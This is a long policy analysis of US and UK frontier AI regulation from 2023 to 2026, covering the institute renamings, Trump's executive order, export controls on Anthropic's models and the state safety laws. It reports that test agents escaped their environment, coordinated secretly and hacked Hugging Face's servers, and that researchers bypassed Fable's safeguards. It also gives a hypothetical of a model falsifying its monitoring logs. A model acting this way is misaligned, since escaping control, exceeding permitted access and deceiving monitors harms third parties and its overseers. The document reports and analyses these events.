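Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons technology committee that the AI Security Institute's new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had always been on security. He is mostly right, but Kraus points out that in 2023 the institute had promised to study bias and misinformation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

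The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

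Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a shift from reducing long-term risks towards promoting speed and competitiveness.

MacKenzie was closer to the truth about testing. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. Carvao has a better case on the rest of the institute's work. In late 2024 the US had announced an international network of safety institutes, but Lutnick now wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community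 Align on AI Safety?*, CAISI's parent body, NIST, had already told partner scientists in March to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House published its action plan in July 2025. Most of it concerns speeding up AI: fewer regulations, quicker permits for data centres, and exports of American technology to allies. But it has a section on testing frontier models, which begins by accepting that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The section makes four recommendations:

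- CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
- CAISI and the national security agencies should examine adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. This work should include comparing the capabilities of American and foreign systems.
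- Federal agencies should give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers.
- CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions should build national security tests and keep them up to date.

None of this requires a developer to hand over a model, report a result or delay a release. Unlike Biden's security memorandum, the plan sets no deadline and no minimum number of tests. Its section on testing omits two subjects that the memorandum included: malicious action without human direction and the automated development of other models. The stated purpose of the tests therefore now largely excludes loss of control.

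Elsewhere, the plan treats the subject as a matter for research. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes models risky to use where lives are at stake. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and on methods for controlling AI systems.

The plan is stricter than voluntary testing in one area, synthetic DNA. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. It also calls for enforcing this instead of relying on the institutions' word. Screening could stop someone who had used a model to help design a pathogen but still had to order the DNA.

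In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. An action plan has even less legal force than an executive order because it only recommends steps to agencies.

### Was it a retreat?

| Country | Measure | Position by early 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Reporting duties under Executive Order 14110 | Abolished | Developers no longer had to report training runs or test results |
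| US | Export rule of January 2025 | Unenforced | The controls on model weights and the caps on chip imports had no practical effect |
| US | Controls on chips for China | Kept, but loosened | Officials began to consider some advanced chips case by case |
| US | AI Safety Institute | Renamed and narrowed | CAISI concentrates on security risks and also opposes foreign regulation |
| US | Voluntary testing | Kept | Rival countries' models became a larger part of the work |
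| UK | AI Safety Institute | Renamed and narrowed | Bias is no longer a focus, and crime became a larger one |
| UK | Voluntary testing | Kept | Nothing in its legal basis |
| UK | Promised law on frontier developers | Delayed | Ministers had not introduced a bill |
| UK | Regulation by existing bodies | Kept | Ministers put more pressure on regulators to support growth |

Kraus argues that liberal democracies in general were retreating from AI safety, and he cites evidence from well beyond the US and UK. In 2023 the G7 produced a detailed code of conduct for AI developers that included tests for biological threats, but its 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI. Kraus lists exceptions, such as joint work among the testing institutes and the British-backed International AI Safety Report, but considers them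 increasingly rare.

The US retreated on reporting duties and at summits, and both governments stopped treating bias as part of this subject. But both institutes kept their staff testing for the risks that had most worried officials in 2023. The important exception was loss of control, which American officials now said little about.

Labour's record is harder to classify. Britain had no frontier law to repeal, so Labour withdrew nothing, but it did not keep its main promise. None of the measures that survived in either country could force a developer to do anything.

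### Why the US changed course

Party politics best explains the timing. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of imposing left-wing ideas on AI, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. By then, according to Leicht, who writes on AI policy, AI safety had a reputation as "a Biden-era instance of tech regulation". Kara Frederick, a conservative policy expert who later joined Trump's staff, said the term was "radioactive in some very conservative circles".

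Ideology also helps explain which subjects were cut. The action plan recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so the officials who wrote the plan were apparently responding more to the framework's reputation than to its text.

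The administration mainly cited competition with China as its justification, and the plan opens by comparing AI to the space race. In late January 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, caused record losses in Nvidia's shares, and one of Trump's donors called it "AI's Sputnik moment". But Trump had already revoked Biden's order before those losses, and Biden had imposed the reporting duties despite the rivalry with China. That rivalry does help explain why testing survived, because officials wanted to examine Chinese models and thought the risks in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have.

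The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* puts more weight on industry. AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, notes that Altman called regulation essential in 2023. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against a California bill that would have placed duties on the developers of the largest models. AI Now also thinks the change began under Biden, whose national security adviser was already presenting the government as an enabler of frontier companies in October 2024.

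The results resemble what the industry wanted. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had urged Congress to keep the US institute, which survived, and the compulsory reports were abolished. This does not show that lobbying caused the outcome, since Trump's party already had reasons to abolish the reports.

A last explanation is that AI had produced benefits but not the harms people feared in 2023. Kraus mentions AI's growing record of success, including OpenAI's claim to more than $10 billion in annual revenue and surveys showing more optimism about AI products in several countries. Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" suggests similar thinking. This may explain why officials felt less urgency, but governments were alarmed in 2023 even though there had been no catastrophe then either.

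Meanwhile, the technical evidence of risk was growing. Ritchie and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4-level models slightly improved a layperson's ability to carry out a biological attack, but not an expert's. OpenAI then rated its later models o1 and o3 as a "medium" risk for biological weapons, which by its own definition meant they could meaningfully help experts. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because of concerns about biological threats. Anyone who argued from the absence of disasters that the risk was low had to discount these warnings, perhaps because they came from the companies themselves.

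### Why Britain delayed

Party ideology explains little of Britain's policy on frontier AI. Labour had promised more regulation than the Conservatives, but followed much the same policy after replacing them in 2024.

Many British observers blamed Washington for the bill's delay. Anonymous Labour sources said ministers had held it back to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked whether American criticism of Europe's approach had caused the delay. Britain had reason to be careful, because most frontier developers are American and Trump threatened tariffs that same month against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought unfair to American companies. AISI's promise not to focus on freedom of speech also seems to have been aimed at Washington,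 since the institute had no power to police speech.

American pressure cannot explain why Labour first hesitated, because ministers had already avoided committing to a bill in July 2024, almost four months before Trump's election. France had also turned against strict rules for general-purpose models by late 2023. It had proposed bringing such models into the EU's AI Act eighteen months earlier, but since then it had gained a promising developer of its own, Mistral.

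The pursuit of growth better explains the early hesitation. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7. It had also limited its ability to raise taxes or borrow, so AI was one of the few ways left to improve public services cheaply. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had predicted savings of up to £40 billion a year. Kyle said he was dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation, and that this called for humility and "statecraft". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment from such companies, which could easily invest elsewhere.

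A frontier law probably would not have slowed Britain's growth much. Ritchie and colleagues argue that most of the economic gain from AI will come from using it, and Labour's bill would have applied only to the few companies that develop the largest models. The main danger was that one of those companies would withhold its models from Britain to avoid the law, which would have hurt users too. A requirement to submit models to tests that some developers already allowed probably carried little risk of this. The risk would have looked larger after February 2025, once the companies could expect the American government to take their side.

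## Why did the US executive start controlling frontier model releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of another. The administration had abolished Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025, but those gave no one the power to delay a release. The main reason for the change was probably that AI models had become much better at hacking, as Anthropic made clear when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. That improvement doesn't explain why officials chose such a blunt method in June, or why they still had not published their rules for later releases by early November.

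| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations |
| 21 May | Trump postpones signing an order on frontier models |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker version, Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide |
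| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring access, a day after Commerce lifts the controls |
| July | AI agents under test at OpenAI break into another company's servers |
| 3 August | The White House announces that its review framework is complete but does not publish it |
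| September | Trump rejects AI regulation on social media |
| Early November | The White House's cyber office declines to release key documents on the framework |

### Mythos and the postponed order

Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model helped find them in practice.

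By early May, White House officials were briefing executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. The White House's cyber office was also working on a requirement that the Pentagon test models before federal, state or local governments used them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Three days later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) mentioned reports that the US and China might coordinate on AI, just before Trump's planned visit to China.

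Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he was concerned about America losing its technological edge.

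The main known change to the draft cut the government's review from 90 days to 30. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the longer review as voluntary, while The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls it mandatory. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, cites press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted only 14 days and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump directly. The White House has not confirmed either report.

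### What the order set up

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June without a ceremony. Much of it concerns defending American computers. For example, he told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The clearinghouse opened in July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

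Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review that would work as follows:

1. The agencies write classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
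3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality and security protect the developer's property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so a public launch could be later still. Press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access, and the developer can decline to take part. If a model gets a high score, the order provides only for early access for the government and the partners.

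The new trigger depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's reporting duties depended mainly on training compute, which becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. But the new threshold is classified, so developers have to ask the government whether a model meets it. The tests cover only hacking, while Biden's definition also included help with biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human control. Trump gave the decision to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, whose testing institute CAISI already had agreements with developers, only has to be consulted.

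Trump also included a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal journal, explained that he could not lawfully have created one in this order anyway, because he would have needed a new law or an existing statute, and he did not invoke one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes the disclaimer as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but points out that a government benchmark for dangerous models is what a mandatory system would need.

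### How an export control stopped a release at home

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. At 5:21pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the government's records.

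The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in the US or abroad, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement could apply inside the US because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, known as a "deemed export". Unlike a chip maker, which knows where it ships its chips, a company selling access over the internet often does not know its users' nationalities. The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not separate them from foreign users at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

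Officials did not need to write a public rule, because the Commerce Department can privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export requires a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the power familiar but the breadth of this use unprecedented.

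The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

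Both grounds have weaknesses. The act covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter does not identify that item. Even Biden's unenforced rule of January 2025 covered a model's weights, not the model as such. The letter also treats using a model over the internet as an export, but the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 hold that remote use of software generally is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A regulation about Chinese and Russian spies is also an odd basis for restricting all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

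The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic later confirmed in a statement reported by MLex (2026). Mayer Brown cites public reports that the method gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence, and Anthropic said officials had given it only a verbal account.

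The US government had also helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic said that it had tested them with American officials, the UK's AISI and private testers over the preceding weeks, for thousands of hours in total. They had found no "universal" bypass that would unlock most of the model's hacking abilities, and Anthropic had said openly that narrower ones would exist. If the company's account is accurate, the government recalled the model over a type of weakness that everyone involved should have expected. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for doing so.

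On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this involved. Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026).

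The controls had lasted eighteen days. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The legal arguments may remain untested, because a court may see little reason to rule on a letter that Lutnick has withdrawn.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

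OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June. It showed the model to the government before release, and officials asked the company to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

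The administration sent OpenAI no letter and imposed no licence requirement, at least in public. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch".

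### The secret framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the order's deadline. The administration would not publish it, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. The official told Axios that the government would not share material with everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

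Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended a briefing the next day and spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed-weight models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, which would involve officials from several agencies, the government would keep models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and log who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public versions, which makes sense for testing safeguards but leaves little time to fix serious problems.

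The framework exempts open models, even if they are as good at hacking as closed ones, and expressly leaves them unrestricted after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since a voluntary arrangement relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill. This is true, but it does not explain why American developers' open models are exempt too. An American developer could avoid review entirely by publishing its model's weights, and Biden's export controls on weights had the same gap.

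Smaller companies complained too. Semafor reported that firms not invited to the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the text published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable rules, objected on X that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026).

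Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the White House science office handed over 132 pages. Officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government also reached an agreement with the non-profit that month, but in early November the White House's cyber office still declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

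### The agents that went beyond their instructions

In July, between the restoration of Fable and the completion of the framework, AI agents broke into real companies' systems without being told to. In the best-documented case, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Press accounts called it the first cyberattack that AI systems planned and carried out themselves.

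OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August explaining why its safeguards had failed, and promised better isolation and monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unapproved message board and that around 700 had joined the attack. By 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) had linked to a report on an incident disclosed by Anthropic, which it called the fourth of its kind.

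These incidents happened too late to have caused the June order or the export controls. They could have influenced the framework, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links them to it by their timing. But Trump had already set the framework's main features on 2 June, and little in its known contents suggests that officials changed those features in response to the incidents.

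The framework would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The agents escaped during internal testing, while the review covers finished models in the last weeks before release. The review also focuses on whether a model can hack, rather than whether it will hack without instructions. The order's section on crime does not help much either, because in it Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and no person intended this break-in.

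A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) revealed in September that the framework also has no public standard for reporting such incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. He wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and he wanted the government to have the power to investigate them and to see more of how companies use models internally. OpenAI's report was detailed and fairly quick, so voluntary disclosure can work, but officials had no way of knowing whether other companies had kept similar incidents quiet.

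### Is this licensing?

The administration says that developers take part voluntarily and that the order expressly rules out licensing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security".

Critics across the political spectrum disagree. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, gives the fullest version of the argument. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government's requests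 to other companies stopped being voluntary once it had shown that it could take a company's best product off the market in an afternoon.

The word "licensing" was accurate for Anthropic for eighteen days, because the letter said it needed a licence. Whether it also applied to OpenAI depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which outsiders don't know and insiders may not either. Both cases came before the framework existed, and the critics do not cite a later one in which the government delayed a model. They have shown that the government controlled two releases in June and could probably do so again, but not that every frontier model now needs approval.

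The Center for American Progress also thinks the export controls contradicted the order's disclaimer. That is a fair criticism of the policy but a weak legal argument. The disclaimer covers only what section 3 of the order authorises, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. Lutnick relied on export law, so he did not need the order. A developer would therefore be mistaken to read the disclaimer as a promise not to block its models.

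The secrecy leaves several legal questions open. The government has not named a statute that supports the framework. It hardly needs one to accept a model that a company offers, but it would need one to stop a release. Export law may not be enough if the courts read it more narrowly than Lutnick did. A company that disagreed with the NSA's decision would not know what standard it had failed or whether it could appeal. Protect Democracy also argues that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify.

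Choosing trusted partners is a further problem, because early access to such a model is valuable to any company. The government has not published its criteria or the partners' names. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee before an election and refuse its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public would have no way to find out. Conner also asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. This matters to Britain, whose institute tested Fable before its release.

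A licensing law would be more demanding on paper, but a developer would at least know what to prove and where to appeal. Several critics of the June actions want the government to have more formal power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It asks Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to court review. Thierer, by contrast, objects because he opposes heavy regulation, whether or not officials publish the rules.

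### Why the administration acted

The jump in hacking ability explains the timing best. White House officials were briefing companies within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and the tests in Trump's order cover only hacking. If officials had changed their minds about AI risk in general, they would presumably have returned to biological weapons and loss of control as well. The explanation is weaker for 12 June, when the trigger was a bypass of uncertain importance in a model that officials had already helped to test. It also doesn't easily explain the exemption for open models, though officials may have thought those models were impossible to control or still too far behind to worry about.

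National security was the reason hacking mattered to this administration more than a separate cause, but it helps explain how the administration controlled releases. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, and some of a president's strongest existing powers over companies come from security and trade law. Biden had also used such powers in 2023, when he based companies' reporting duties on the Defense Production Act. Security worries were also a reason not to limit releases. Trump had postponed his own order for fear of losing America's lead, and Stratfor warned that limiting American releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory.

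Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. They had been in conflict since February, when the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, regards the GPT-5.6 case as answering whether Anthropic was singled out. The case is good evidence that officials wanted some control over every leading developer, but the public record doesn't settle whether they treated Anthropic more harshly because of the feud. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after its own. That difference may reflect timing, since Anthropic was the first to announce a model with these abilities and officials could not ask it to limit a launch that had already happened.

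Industry lobbying better explains why the order was weak than why it was issued. If the reports are right, the companies wanted to give the government two weeks, the first draft gave it three months, and after technology leaders called Trump, he settled on one month. This success did little for the companies, because ten days after Trump signed the order, his commerce secretary used a power they had not been negotiating over, and it took effect in ninety minutes.

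The administration did not come to support AI regulation in general. In September, after the agent incidents, Trump was posting against it on Truth Social. Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, described Trump as "violently opposed" to regulation and pointed out that he was regulating AI at the same time. Trump may not have seen a contradiction, if he thought of the June measures as security operations and of regulation as the work of Congress or a civilian agency. The distinction matters less to developers, who can lose a product either way. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described the result as a "shadow AI policy", made case by case and without clear rules.

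*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the White House announced an agreement with American AI developers on 4 December. The developers would set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and hire an outside auditor to check their models' safety. The commitments would be voluntary, like those companies made to Biden in 2023, and the companies would again write the standards themselves. An outside auditor would be a meaningful addition if it could publish its findings.

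## What binding rules have US states and Congress passed or proposed?

States, chiefly California and New York, have passed the only binding American laws written for frontier developers. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but neither gives officials the power to stop a release. Several bills in Congress would grant that power, but none had become law by early December 2026.

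### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model's weights from theft and make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

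The most disputed clause barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Opponents objected that no developer could know in advance what a court would call unreasonable. Supporters replied that companies already face this uncertainty under negligence law, which requires reasonable care. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

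OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After legislators amended it, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. These objections conflict, since meeting the first would require a wider law, while meeting the second would mean regulating uses, as British ministers preferred.

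Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of what models could do, and asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. State bills were already shifting from liability towards transparency, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, attributes partly to the dispute over SB 1047. It found that bills in California, New York and Michigan would make major developers publish how they assess risks, reduce them and secure their models.

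### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which must also have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales is therefore exempt from the heavier duties. SB 1047 would have covered it, because that bill's thresholds were based on how much a developer spent on training.

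SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
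- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, reduces the risks and protects its weights. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The developer must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Most of these requirements resemble the Seoul commitments, and companies still choose their own thresholds, but a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law.

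Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Employees who warn of a catastrophic danger have legal protection from retaliation.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

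### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its penalties went up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it based on SB 53. They passed the amendments in early 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

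| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold | Over $100 million in training compute | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Essentially as in SB 53 |
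| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. These developers must file a statement identifying their owners with the office and help pay its costs. There may be a third state law on frontier developers, because the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) refers to three.

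### One developer under both laws

Suppose a California company called Larch has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, sells it in California and New York, and had $700 million in revenue in 2026. It must publish a safety framework, and one document can probably satisfy both states. New York also requires it to file its ownership statement and pay its share of the new office's costs.

On Monday 1 March 2027, Larch's engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it, and conclude that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Both laws treat this sort of deception as a critical safety incident, even though nobody is hurt. Larch must report it to New York by Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March. If it reports to neither, each state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it fails to report again, New York's maximum rises to $3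 million, while California's stays at $1 million.

Neither state could stop Larch from releasing the model the next day. If Larch's framework ruled out the release, Larch would be breaking the law, but it could easily afford the fine.

If Larch had revenue of $400 million, neither state would require it to have a framework. It would still have to report the incident, though California could not fine it for failing to do so. If it had trained the model with 8 × 10^25 operations, neither law would apply, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

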